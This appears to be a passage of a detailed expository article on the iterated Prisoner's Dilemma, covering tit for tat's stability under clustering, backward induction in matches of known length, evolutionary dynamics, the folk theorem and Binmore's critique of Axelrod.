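$$q\,\frac{R}{1-w} + (1-q)\left(S+\frac{wP}{1-w}\right) > q\left(T+\frac{wP}{1-w}\right) + (1-q)\frac{P}{1-w}.$$

Collecting the terms in q gives the tipping share:

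$$q > \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+\dfrac{R-wP}{1-w}-T}.$$

At w = 0.9, the tipping share for TFT is 1/17 of the population, or about 5.9 percent, so TFT shrank when it started with 2 percent and grew when it started with 90 percent.

| w | Mean number of rounds | Share of meetings with other TFT players needed when TFT is rare | Share of the population needed under random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/5 | no share is enough |
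| 2/3 | 3 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1/11 | 1/7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/21 | 1/17 |
| 0.99654 | 289 | 1/579 | 1/575 |

The two requirements are almost the same, and both tiny, for long relationships, but they differ widely for short ones. At w = 2/3, which gives a mean of three rounds, TFT is only just collectively stable, and TFT players who mix randomly would need to make up a third of the population before their strategy could grow. The stability theorem therefore shows that TFT could last in relationships this short once it was established, but it would first have to become that common.

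### Kinship as a starting point

Families provide one source of clusters. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour helping a relative even when this reduces the helper's own reproduction, because the relative is likely to carry the same genes. In the donation game, a helper gives up c so that the other player gains b, and selection favours helping when rb > c, where r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so with b = 3 and c = 1, the helper gives up 1 and gains 1.5 through the sibling. Cooperating is then the better choice even in a single round and even if the sibling defects, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

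Axelrod and Hamilton suggest that cooperation could begin among close relatives and then spread beyond them. Animals often cannot be certain who their relatives are, and one clue to kinship is whether the other animal cooperates in return. Selection would favour animals that stopped helping those that did not reciprocate. Once cooperation depended on reciprocity, it could also work between animals that were less closely related or unrelated.

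The cluster condition shows how much repetition can help. In the donation game it becomes

$$p > \frac{c(1-w)}{b-cw}.$$

If players never meet again, w is zero and the condition is p > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with p in place of r. For b = 3 and c = 1, newcomers would need more than a third of their meetings to be with each other. At w = 0.9 they would need just over one in 21, so relatives could make up a much smaller share of the players they meet.

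Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers play TFT. If a carrier inherited it from one parent, each full sibling has an even chance of carrying it too. If a tenth of the carrier's matches are with siblings and the rest are with defectors, the share of its matches that are with other carriers, p, is 1/20. That is just enough for TFT to spread at w = 0.9. First cousins share such a gene with a probability of 1/8, so a carrier who met only first cousins would meet more than enough other carriers at w = 0.9, but not quite enough at w = 2/3.

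### Why clusters of defectors cannot do the same

Axelrod proves that small groups of defectors cannot invade a population of TFT players, even if small groups of TFT players can invade a population of defectors. A nice strategy that resists any lone newcomer also resists any cluster of newcomers, whatever share of their meetings is with each other.

The proof compares newcomers' overall score with the R/(1 − w) that residents using a nice strategy earn with each other. Newcomers earn no more than this against residents, since otherwise a single newcomer could have invaded. They also earn no more than this against each other, because two players using the same strategy have equal expected totals and no round gives a pair more than 2R between them. Their overall score is a weighted average of the two, so it cannot exceed R/(1 − w) either.

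At w = 0.9, an ALLD player among TFT players scores 10 against another defector and 14 against a TFT player, while TFT players score 30 with each other. Clustering lowers the defectors' average score, since each meeting with another defector replaces a higher-scoring one with a TFT player. Axelrod compares this asymmetry to a ratchet, which allows social evolution to move towards cooperation but not back.

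The ratchet works only while w stays above the threshold for stability and newcomers are rare. Even then, newcomers can earn as much as the residents, though not more. Axelrod's claim that a nice strategy can resist clusters "no matter how large" refers to the share of meetings that newcomers have with each other, not their share of the population. Under random mixing at w = 2/3, an influx that made defectors more than two thirds of the population would eliminate TFT. At w = 0.9, defectors would have to exceed 16/17 of the population, so TFT is much harder to dislodge when relationships are long.

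### How much depends on the clusters

Without any clustering, TFT has to reach the tipping share by luck, for example through chance events in a small population. Partial clustering reduces the amount of luck required. Suppose each player has a share p of its matches with its own kind and meets the rest of its partners at random from the whole population. At w = 0.9, a TFT player's average then exceeds a defector's by

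$$20p + (1-p)(17q-1).$$

If this is positive for a very small q, it is also positive for every larger q. A cluster that can start to spread will therefore keep spreading, as long as its members continue to meet each other at the same rate. If clustering is too weak for that, TFT still has a tipping share, but it is lower than under random mixing.

| Share of meetings set aside for one's own kind | Tipping share at w = 0.9 | Tipping share at w = 2/3 |
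|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 33.3% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 29.3% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| 10% | none | 11.1% |

Axelrod's calculation also assumes that the newcomers have almost no effect on the defectors' scores. That is reasonable for the average defector in a large population, but not for a defector next to the cluster. The difference matters when players copy their neighbours. In one of Axelrod's models, players occupy the squares of a grid, play only their four neighbours, and switch to the most successful neighbour's strategy if that neighbour scored higher on average than they did.

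Two adjacent TFT players on such a grid have a quarter of their matches with each other, well above the thresholds of 1/21 and 1/7. At w = 0.9 they average 14.25 points, while the defectors next to them average 11, so those defectors switch to TFT. At w = 2/3 the two TFT players average 3.75. Defectors elsewhere average 3, but those next to the pair average 4 because each exploits one TFT player. The TFT players copy these neighbours, and cooperation disappears after one generation. A square block of four would succeed at the same w, since each member has two cooperative neighbours and averages 5.5 points. When relationships are short, the size and position of a cluster can therefore matter even if it meets Axelrod's condition.

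The model does not explain where clusters come from. Since its players cannot choose their partners, something else has to bring the cooperators together. Early observers of the US Senate described treachery, while later ones found a strong norm of returning favours. Axelrod suggests that cooperation there may have begun among legislators who shared boarding houses, or within state delegations. He also imagines a business school teacher who trains a class to cooperate and reciprocate, and whose graduates then do enough business with one another to benefit from the lesson.

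In the historical case that Axelrod examines most closely, cooperation began with interruptions that affected both opponents, rather than with a group of cooperators who mostly met each other. Soldiers in opposing trenches in the First World War often avoided harming each other for long periods, provided the other side did the same. According to Axelrod, the earliest restraint may have come from meals being served at the same time on both sides, and bad weather sometimes stopped the fighting as well. Because both sides held their fire together, neither had to risk cooperating first with committed defectors. Units in neighbouring sectors could then copy the arrangement, which supports Axelrod's view that reciprocity can grow from small beginnings.

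## Whether cooperation depends on not knowing the last round

Axelrod's thresholds assume that w is the same after every round, so players can never be certain that a round is their last. Game theorists have usually treated this uncertainty as essential to cooperation, because self-interested players who know the length of a match seem bound to defect from the start. Critics reply that a random ending isn't enough, because people die and firms close, so both sides know that no relationship can last forever. In some models, players cooperate for most of the match even when they know, or very nearly know, which round is the last.

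### Solving a match of known length backwards

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the backward induction argument in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). If both players know that a match will last exactly ten rounds, both will defect in round 10 whatever happened before. Their choices in round 9 therefore can't be rewarded or punished later, so they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so each player ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 they would get if both always cooperated.

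The conclusion holds even if the players don't reason in this order. Suppose two strategies formed a Nash equilibrium with some cooperation in it. A player who cooperates in the last round where either player does so would do better to defect in that round and every later one. Defecting gains that player at least a point immediately. In each later round, the player would have got P, because both players were going to defect, and by always defecting the player still gets at least P. So no Nash equilibrium of a match of known length includes any cooperation in actual play.

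When the ending is random and w is constant, backward induction has no last round to start from, so cooperation becomes possible. The step from one round to the round before still works. If both players were sure to defect from round 41 onwards, they would have no reason to cooperate in round 40. But nothing shows that they will defect from round 41 onwards, because that round is no closer to a known end than round 1 was. At w = 0.9, a player who defects against GRIM in round 40 gains 2 points immediately and then loses 2 points per round over an expected nine further rounds, as in round 1.

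### A known limit on an unknown length

The philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out in 1983 that the argument works even if players do not know the exact length of a match, as long as both know an upper limit on the number of rounds. John Carroll stated the point more mathematically in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987), and questioned the significance of results, such as Michael Taylor's, that rely on infinitely many rounds.

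Such limits seem easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper, Jones, who cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live for a thousand years. Jones and a customer, Smith, can therefore be sure they will never make a trillion transactions. If they somehow reached the trillionth, they would know it was the last and would defect, so the induction could begin there.

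The argument is most convincing for a short match. If the length is equally likely to be any number of rounds from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5 rounds, and the chance of another round after the first is 0.9, as in Axelrod's usual example.

| Round reached | Chance of another round | Expected number of further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1 |
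| 9 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Through round 8, the chance of another round is at least 2/3, which would be enough for TFT to resist every newcomer if the chance were constant. But any pair that reaches round 10 knows that it is the last round, so both players defect. In round 9, there is an even chance of another round, but both players would defect in round 10 whatever happened in round 9, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. The players therefore have no cooperative equilibrium, even though they do not know how long their match will last.

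Now suppose that w is always 0.9, except that a match must stop at round 1,000 if it gets that far. The chance of reaching that round is

$$0.9^{999} \approx 2 \times 10^{-46}.$$

The cut-off shortens the average match by less than 10⁻⁴⁴ of a round, yet it eliminates every cooperative equilibrium. At the start of the match, planning to defect against TFT in round 1,000 is worth only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ points more than planning to cooperate there. The economist Roy Radner proposed the *epsilon equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by switching strategy. By that standard, two TFT players are practically in equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, note a weakness in such definitions, because a gain that looks negligible over a whole match can be large compared with what remains near its end. A player who did reach round 1,000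 could gain 2 points by defecting, which would be a large part of what was left to win.

Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied to Carroll that his conclusion comes from how he models an uncertain length. If the length is uncertain but has a known limit, the game reduces to an ordinary finitely repeated one, so cooperation unravels. They proposed a probabilistic model instead. In a match with a constant w, every round has some chance of being followed by another, so there is no limit on the match's length.

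The dispute is then about which model fits real relationships. If Smith and Jones know the chance of another sale after every sale, they also know the first point at which that chance is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they would then have to know today that their last possible sale will take place at, say, noon on 10 June 2030. People hardly ever know this. They know a loose upper limit, such as a thousand years, but not the lowest upper limit.

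A loose limit may not be enough to start the induction. The argument depends on what Smith and Jones would think if they had already made almost a trillion transactions. By then they would have good reason to doubt their earlier assumptions about lifespans and the speed of sales. The argument works only if they know a limit that they would still believe in as they reached it, and each expects the other to still believe in it too.

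The match with a cut-off at round 1,000 shows how demanding this is. Suppose the players allow a one-in-a-trillion chance that they have been misinformed and that w is really 0.999 with no cut-off. Such a match has about a 37 percent chance of reaching round 1,000. If the players get there, the odds that they were misinformed are therefore around 10³³ to 1. They would then expect about another thousand rounds and would have good reason to keep cooperating. In the match of 1 to 10 rounds, by contrast, one pair in ten reaches the last round, and getting there is no reason to doubt the rules. Kavka's argument is strong for limits that players may well reach, such as a fixed term of office, and much weaker for remote ones.

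Becker and Cudd observed that the induction can start without a definite limit on the number of rounds, as long as the chance of another round, w, becomes low and stays low. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who cooperates loses at least 1 point now, and no later round can give more than 4 points above the 1 point that a defector is sure to get. Once w has fallen below 1/5 for good, the expected number of further rounds is less than 1/4, so the expected gain from them is less than 1 point and can't make up for the loss. Both players will defect from then on, and the induction works backwards from that round. This version is more realistic because it allows for a customer who might always come back once more. But both players must still identify the same round in advance, and each must expect the other to have done so.

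### When the chance of another round keeps falling

Some relationships do become steadily less likely to continue, and the effect on cooperation depends on how far w falls. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the chance of another round declines towards one half without ever reaching it:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma^t}{2}.$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, w stays close to 1 for a long time, and the average match can be made as long as one likes. The payoffs are R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, and T is either 5 or 4. If T is 5, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however close γ is to 1. If T is 4 and γ is close enough to 1, permanent cooperation is an equilibrium, along with many other patterns of play.

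The difference comes from the distant rounds, where w is barely above one half and players expect only slightly more than one further round. A player who defects against a cooperator there can expect to lose slightly more than 2 points from future cooperation, which outweighs an immediate gain of 2 points (T = 4) but not one of 3 points (T = 5). With T = 5, cooperation therefore collapses in the distant rounds and then, by backward induction, in all the earlier ones. Axelrod's payoffs are like the T = 4 version, since defecting gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each later round. GRIM could therefore sustain cooperation in such a match, but TFT could not, because w eventually falls below the 2/3 it needs.

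In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) studied the more extreme case in which w falls towards zero without reaching it. This rules out cooperation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because w must eventually become too small for future gains to outweigh the fixed amount a player gives up by cooperating. The induction therefore works even though no round is certain to be the last.

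Cooperation can survive if players choose how much to cooperate instead of simply cooperating or defecting. Suppose that giving an amount x lowers the giver's payoff by x² and raises the receiver's by x, so a small gift takes much less from the giver than it adds to the receiver. The chance of another round is 1/2 after round 1, 1/4 after round 2, 1/8 after round 3 and so on. The players each give 1/8 in the first round and halve the gift every round, and both stop for good if either fails to give. A player who withholds the first gift gains 1/64, or about 0.016, but loses a net 0.059 in the second round, which takes place half the time, for an expected loss of at least 0.029. The same comparison favours giving in every later round, because the gain from withholding shrinks as the chance of another round falls.

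Bernheim and Dasgupta found the exact dividing line for a broad class of games with smoothly varying choices and an inefficient one-round equilibrium. Some cooperation is possible only if w declines slowly enough for this sum to stay finite:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \ln w_t > -\infty.$$

"Slowly" is a generous term here, since even a chance that halves every round qualifies.

### Cooperating up to a known last round

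Benoît and Krishna argue that the distinction between finite and infinite matches matters less than whether players can reward or punish each other at the end. Suppose ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma are followed by one round of a different game, in which both players get 4 points if they both choose A, 1 point if they both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching choices are equilibria, so the players can agree to choose A if nobody has defected and B otherwise. Defecting in round 10 then gains 2 points but loses 3 in the final round, so cooperating in all ten rounds is an equilibrium even though both players know when the match ends. A match made up only of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds has no such final reward because its last round has only one equilibrium.

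Doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation even when both players know which round is last. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) considered a match of known length between two players, Row and Col. Col thinks there is a small chance q that Row can only play tit for tat (TFT), though Row can in fact play anything.

1. If Row ever defects when TFT would have cooperated, Col learns that Row is an ordinary self-interested player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end.
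2. Col can cooperate until Row's first defection and defect after that. With n rounds left and Axelrod's payoffs, this is worth at least 2qn − 1 points more than constant mutual defection. If q is 1 percent and 100 rounds remain, the advantage is at least 1 point.
3. Row therefore has a reputation worth protecting. Defecting brings a one-off gain, while imitating TFT keeps Col's cooperation available. With enough rounds left, Row imitates TFT with certainty.

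With Axelrod's payoffs, their formula implies that Row plays exactly like TFT while more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if q is 10 percent and 602 if it is 1 percent. In some equilibria Col also defects early, but only a limited number of times, and both players would do better without these defections. In the other equilibria, nobody defects earlier than one round before Row's limit, so if q is 10 percent, the first 937 rounds of a 1,000-round match are cooperative. The limit does not depend on the length of the match, so cooperation takes up almost all of a sufficiently long one.

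These figures guarantee nothing for a match of ten rounds, though Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are far from tight. The pattern of cooperation followed by late defection does match how people play. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, found that experienced players in ten-round matches typically cooperated until shortly before the end. A model with infinitely many rounds gives no particular reason to expect this pattern.

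The doubt can be indirect. Even if Row is not a TFT player and Col knows it, Row still has a reason to imitate TFT if Row isn't sure that Col knows. Col then has a reason to play along. The same holds if the only uncertainty is about whether Row knows that Col knows, and so on. A fact is *common knowledge* when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Row is an ordinary player.

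But the result depends on what the players are unsure about. Kreps and colleagues also tried a version in which each player suspects that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. Long cooperation is then one equilibrium but is no longer guaranteed. If only one player has this suspicion, both defect throughout. Benoît and Krishna show that a single type of small doubt can support almost any pattern of payoffs that gives each player more than mutual defection. The theory therefore explains how rational players could cooperate in a match of known length, but it predicts cooperation only if their doubts are about something like TFT.

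Players may also be unable to carry out the strategy that backward induction leads to. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, treats strategies as simple machines, each with a fixed number of internal states that determine its next move. GRIM needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in round 100 needs 100 states to count the rounds. While both sides cooperate, the machine receives the same signal every round. If it has fewer states than there are rounds, it eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats the same moves, so it must defect early or not at all.

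Suppose that both players in a 100-round match are limited to 50 states and use GRIM. Neither could start defecting later than round 50, and defecting then would gain 2 points but lose 100 over the next 50 rounds, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium. Abraham Neyman published results of this kind in 1985. They apply better to organisms or very simple programs than to people, who can easily count to 100.

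Finally, the players may know the length almost perfectly. Each backward step in the induction requires one more level of knowledge. In a ten-round game, to defect in round 9, a player must know that the other will defect in round 10, and to defect in round 8, must know that the other knows this too. Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (1999) shows that cooperation is possible even when the players always know the length T to within a few rounds and, with probability 1 − ε, know it exactly. In that case they also know that they know it, up to about εT levels. If T is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, they have about ten levels of knowledge, which take the induction back only about ten rounds from the end.

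*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) uses a simpler arrangement. One player sees the true number of rounds and the other sees a number that is five too low, but neither knows which number they have. A player who sees 20 knows that the match will last 20 or 25 rounds. But the other player may have seen 25 and would then think that it might last 30, a player who had seen 30 would allow for 35, and so on. Each player knows a limit, but no limit is common knowledge, and cooperation until the second-last round is an equilibrium. This answers Kavka's argument, because the players can be certain of a limit, even quite a close one, without the backward induction getting started. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, likewise found that players with privately known deadlines can cooperate even when the deadlines are so closely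 linked that the players come arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the end.

The induction also assumes that players keep expecting rational defection whatever they have seen. By round 9 of a ten-round match, a player might have seen the other cooperate eight times, though the theory predicts defection every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wlodek Rabinowicz and others for the objection that it is unrealistic for the player to remain as confident as before that the other will defect next. Jordan Howard Sobel defended the paradox in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, first published in 1993, by assuming that players would still be rational and expect rationality even if they had been cooperating. He stressed that this has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

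### Ever earlier defection under natural selection

Evolving populations don't reason about the last round, but selection can produce the same unravelling. Suppose everyone plays ten-round matches by cooperating for a set number of rounds and then defecting, or defecting sooner if the other player does. A newcomer who defects one round earlier than the residents always scores 2 points more against a resident than residents score against each other.

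| Rounds of cooperation between residents | Residents' score | Score of a newcomer who defects one round earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 32 |
| 9 | 28 | 30 |
| 8 | 26 | 28 |
| 5 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 0 | 10 | none possible |

Each successful newcomer lowers everyone's score, until all players defect from round 1. Cressman (1996), in *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that mutual defection is stable for any known number of rounds. He also showed that a population starting with a mixture of strategies always moves to an equilibrium, which is constant defection when the match length is known.

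This can take a long time. If strategies reproduce in proportion to their scores, players who defect only in round 10 need roughly 190 generations to grow from 1 percent to 99 percent of a population that otherwise cooperates throughout. In a 200-round match, the same 2 points are a much smaller share of the total score, and the first step alone takes nearly 4,000 generations. In the simulations in Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors eliminated it. Nachbar also argued that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulation because the limited set of strategies had changed the game's equilibria. Constant defection, the only equilibrium outcome in the full game, was not an equilibrium among those strategies.

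A small tournament among readers of an online forum shows how cooperation starts to unravel when players know which round is the last. Every match lasted exactly 100 rounds, and the entrants knew it. All of the top five strategies could defect first. The winner played tit for tat, but switched to permanent defection if the other player defected before round 7, and always defected in the last two rounds. The organiser then added a second group's entries and ran a simulation of 1,000 generations. By generation 600 only three strategies survived: two that defected in the last two rounds and one that defected in the last three. The one that defected in the last three beat each of the others by 397 points to 390, and grew from under a fifth of the population to more than two thirds by the end. No strategy undercut it by defecting from round 97, because no new strategies could enter.

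New strategies can also bring cooperation back. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, first modelled a population containing only players like those in the table, in which mutants kept appearing. Constant defection was stable when mutation was rare enough. They then added *Followers* and *Convincers*. Followers defect in round 1 but start cooperating if the other player cooperated. Convincers cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the other player does, which gives Followers a chance to respond.

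Among defectors, Followers defect too and earn the same score, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. This drift can allow Convincers to spread. In a ten-round match with Axelrod's payoffs, a Convincer who plans to defect only in round 10 scores 8 points against a constant defector and 29 against a Follower willing to cooperate to the end. The Convincer's average score exceeds the defectors' 10 points once such Followers make up more than 2/21 of the population, or about 9.5 percent. Cooperation then spreads, players who defect earlier and earlier undercut it, and the cycle can begin again. Lindgren and Verendel found cycles for a large range of payoffs, even with extremely low mutation rates.

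Variation among the players can also limit the unravelling. McNamara, Barta and Houston (2004) showed in *Variation in behaviour promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* that high levels of cooperation can be stable in a match with a fixed maximum length if something maintains enough variation in behaviour. To see why, suppose two of the players in the table are still cooperating, and one is deciding whether to defect now or in the next round. Waiting gains 2 points if the partner plans to cooperate in both rounds, but loses 1 point if the partner defects now and 2 if the partner defects in the next round. If everyone plans to start defecting in the same round, the best reply is to start one round earlier. But if partners' plans are spread evenly over all ten rounds and the option of never defecting first, the best reply is to cooperate for eight rounds and defect in round 9.

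In such a population, selection works against players who defect very early and those who wait too long. It would also soon reduce the variety of plans if no new ones appeared. Lindgren and Verendel found stable defection when mutation was rare, which shows that a few mutants are not always enough to maintain that variety.

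## The view that reciprocity is one equilibrium among many

If players never know which round is the last, backward induction no longer forces them to defect, but they may still not cooperate. Game theorists knew long before Axelrod that repeated games without a known end have cooperative equilibria, along with a huge number of others, including constant defection and arrangements in which one player regularly exploits the other. They object that the stability of TFT was no surprise, and that the arrival of players at one equilibrium rather than another still needs explaining.

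### The folk theorem

John Nash saw from the start that patient players can sustain cooperation over an endless series of rounds, for instance by playing GRIM, according to Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012). Flood quoted Nash's correspondence on the point in 1952. Several authors proved a general result, known as the *folk theorem*, in the early 1950s, according to the game theorist Ken Binmore's 1998 review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*.

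A player can always get at least P a round by defecting every time, so no equilibrium can give anyone less. The folk theorem shows that this is almost the only restriction. If a mixture of the four possible outcomes gives both players an average above P, some equilibrium produces those averages, or comes as close as one likes, provided w is close enough to 1. For example, if both players cooperate in 70 percent of rounds and the same player exploits the other in the remaining 30 percent, the exploited player averages 2.1 points and the other 3.6, both above P.

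To prove this, suppose the players follow a fixed sequence of moves that produces the mixture, and both defect forever if either departs from it. A player who departs can gain a few points once, but then loses the difference between the agreed average and P in every later round. As w approaches 1, the expected number of later rounds grows without limit, so the loss eventually outweighs the gain.

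James Friedman, who later entered GRIM in Axelrod's tournaments, published a version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) showed that players can sustain any outcome both prefer to a single-round equilibrium, by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to games that allow harsher punishments. The Prisoner's Dilemma allows no harsher punishment, because mutual defection is both the single-round equilibrium and the worst outcome one player can impose on another.

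For GRIM, the required w is easy to find. A player who defects gains T − R once and loses R − P in each later round, of which there are w/(1 − w) on average. Cooperation is an equilibrium when

$$T-R \le \frac{w}{1-w}(R-P), \quad\text{or}\quad w \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

This is the first of TFT's two stability bounds, and it equals 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs. Below it, no equilibrium between players who do not randomise includes even one round of mutual cooperation. The two players together can never earn more than 2R a round, so at least one of them expects no more than R a round from the future, and that player does better by defecting in a round when both are meant to cooperate.

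Taking turns to exploit each other can work at an even lower w. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up 1 point now (P − S) to gain 4 in the next round (T − P), if there is one. This is worthwhile when w is at least 1/4.

### Other equilibria at w = 0.9

Each pattern below is an equilibrium at w = 0.9 if both players answer any departure from it by defecting forever.

| Pattern | One player's expected total | The other's |
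|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| Both cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even rounds | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| One always cooperates; the other defects in odd rounds | 14.2 | 40.5 |
| Both cooperate in round 1 and every sixth round after it | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Both always defect | 10 | 10 |

The player who always cooperates in the fourth pattern scores poorly but would do no better by defecting. Defecting in an odd round would leave that player with 10 points from then on. Defecting in an even round, when the other player cooperates, would bring 14 points, compared with 15.8 for continuing to cooperate.

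In *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, Maskin (2009) uses the third pattern, a strategy he calls ALT, to show that inefficient behaviour can be hard to dislodge. A lone newcomer in a population of ALT players can either follow the pattern and do no better than they do, or break it and face permanent defection. ALT is therefore collectively stable, although it wastes half the opportunities to cooperate. Maskin concludes that a theory allowing so many outcomes is "practically unfalsifiable".

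### Whether the threats are worth carrying out

One way to narrow the list is to reject equilibria that rest on empty threats. *Subgame perfection* requires strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including those that would never occur if players followed the strategies, whereas Nash equilibrium requires this only at the start. If a player would be better off not carrying out a punishment, the equilibrium fails this test.

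TFT fails it with Axelrod's payoffs. Suppose both players use TFT, but one has just defected once. If the other retaliates, the two will take turns defecting, and the retaliating player will get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If that player lets the defection pass, mutual cooperation resumes at 3 points a round. The same comparison between alternating and cooperating gave TFT's second stability bound, so retaliating does at least as well as letting the defection pass only if w is at most 2/3.

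If both players have just defected, TFT requires them to continue defecting for 1 point a round. A player who cooperates once and then returns to TFT gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on instead. Continuing to defect pays only if

$$\frac{P}{1-w} \ge \frac{S+wT}{1-w^2}, \quad\text{or}\quad w \le \frac{1}{4}.$$

Tit for tat is stable only when w is at least 2/3, so no value of w meets all three conditions. At w = 0.9, retaliating after a single defection earns 26.3 points, while forgiving it earns 30. After mutual defection, following tit for tat earns 10 points, while cooperating once earns 23.7.

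Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that TFT is subgame perfect only for exact combinations of the payoffs and w. In the donation game this occurs at w = c/b, where every sequence of moves does equally well against TFT. They also proved that if either player's strategy responds only to the other's past moves, both players always defect in any subgame perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in w.

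This result also applies to GRIM as Axelrod defines it. A GRIM player who has defected would go back to cooperating in the next round, just as the other player began to defect forever. Changing the strategy to defect forever after any defection, including one's own, fixes this. Once both players expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating, so this version is subgame perfect whenever w is at least 1/2.

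Axelrod's stability theorem does not need subgame perfection. Two TFT players who never make mistakes never have to retaliate against each other, and natural selection does not shape responses to situations that never arise, as André points out in *Evolutionary parsimony*. TFT's failure to be subgame perfect matters more for people who can reconsider their strategy after a defection. They would be tempted to leave the defection unpunished, and a partner who expected this would have less reason to cooperate.

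### Binmore on the fame of tit for tat

Binmore's first complaint is that Axelrod is credited with discovering that cooperation can be an equilibrium, which the folk theorem had established more than 25 years earlier. The jacket of *The Complexity of Cooperation* praised Axelrod's groundbreaking work in game theory, and people usually took this to mean that discovery. Binmore does credit Axelrod with drawing attention to evolution as a way of selecting among equilibria, which became the standard approach to the problem. He thinks this contribution has nothing to do with TFT in particular.

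He then argues that TFT was less successful than its reputation suggests, relying on work by Bruce Linster. Linster repeated Axelrod's ecological simulation with the same 63 programs but infinitely repeated matches. TFT was again the most common survivor, but it made up only slightly more than a sixth of the population. When Linster varied the starting shares, TFT finished as the most common strategy about a quarter of the time. When he started with all 26 machines that have at most two internal states, GRIM usually ended up with more than half the population.

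A quarter is still a good record for one program among 63. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) also offers an explanation for GRIM's success. Linster's two-state machines include strategies that keep trying to cooperate however often the other player punishes them, and GRIM is good at exploiting these. In Axelrod's second tournament, GRIM came 52nd out of 62 and did worst of the 39 nice entries, because other programs tried an occasional defection and it never forgave them. Axelrod's and Linster's evidence therefore depends on which opponents were included, which supports Binmore's doubts about treating any one strategy as the model for cooperation in general.

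Binmore also disputes that evolution favours nice strategies. In 1987 Axelrod let strategies evolve by mutation and recombination in 40 computer runs of 50 generations each. In 11 of the runs, strategies that defected first were thriving at the end. Axelrod expected them to die out once they had eliminated the players they exploited, as ALLD does in a population that starts with ALLC, ALLD and TFT.

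Binmore accepts this reasoning for ALLD but not for a strategy he calls TAT-FOR-TIT. It defects until the other player also defects, then cooperates until the other player defects again. Against ALLC it defects forever. Two TAT-FOR-TIT players defect once and cooperate from then on, so they can prosper without anyone to exploit. If TAT-FOR-TIT replaces ALLD in the starting population, either it or TFT may survive, depending on the initial shares. In much longer simulations by D. Probst, TFT and similar strategies succeeded early, but strategies that began by defecting later took over.

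Axelrod saw four virtues in Tit for Tat. Binmore accepts only one of them, retaliation, and only for two-player games, because in a larger group someone other than the victim can punish a defector.

### How mistakes could select for cooperation

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, tried to show that evolution itself picks out the efficient equilibria. Their argument relies on players occasionally making the wrong move by accident. Maskin explains it with ALT:

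1. Sooner or later a mistake breaks the alternating pattern, and two ALT players then defect forever.
2. A mutant plays exactly like ALT until the pattern breaks, and then cooperates once as a signal.
3. If the other player also cooperates in that round, the mutant cooperates from then on. Otherwise it defects, as ALT would.

The signal slightly lowers the mutant's payoff when the other player is an ordinary ALT player. When two mutants meet, it turns permanent defection into lasting cooperation. A similar mutant can invade any other population that forgoes much of the available payoff, so an evolutionarily stable strategy must earn close to R a round. Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that such strategies exist. TFT is a poor candidate because a single mistake disrupts cooperation between two TFT players.

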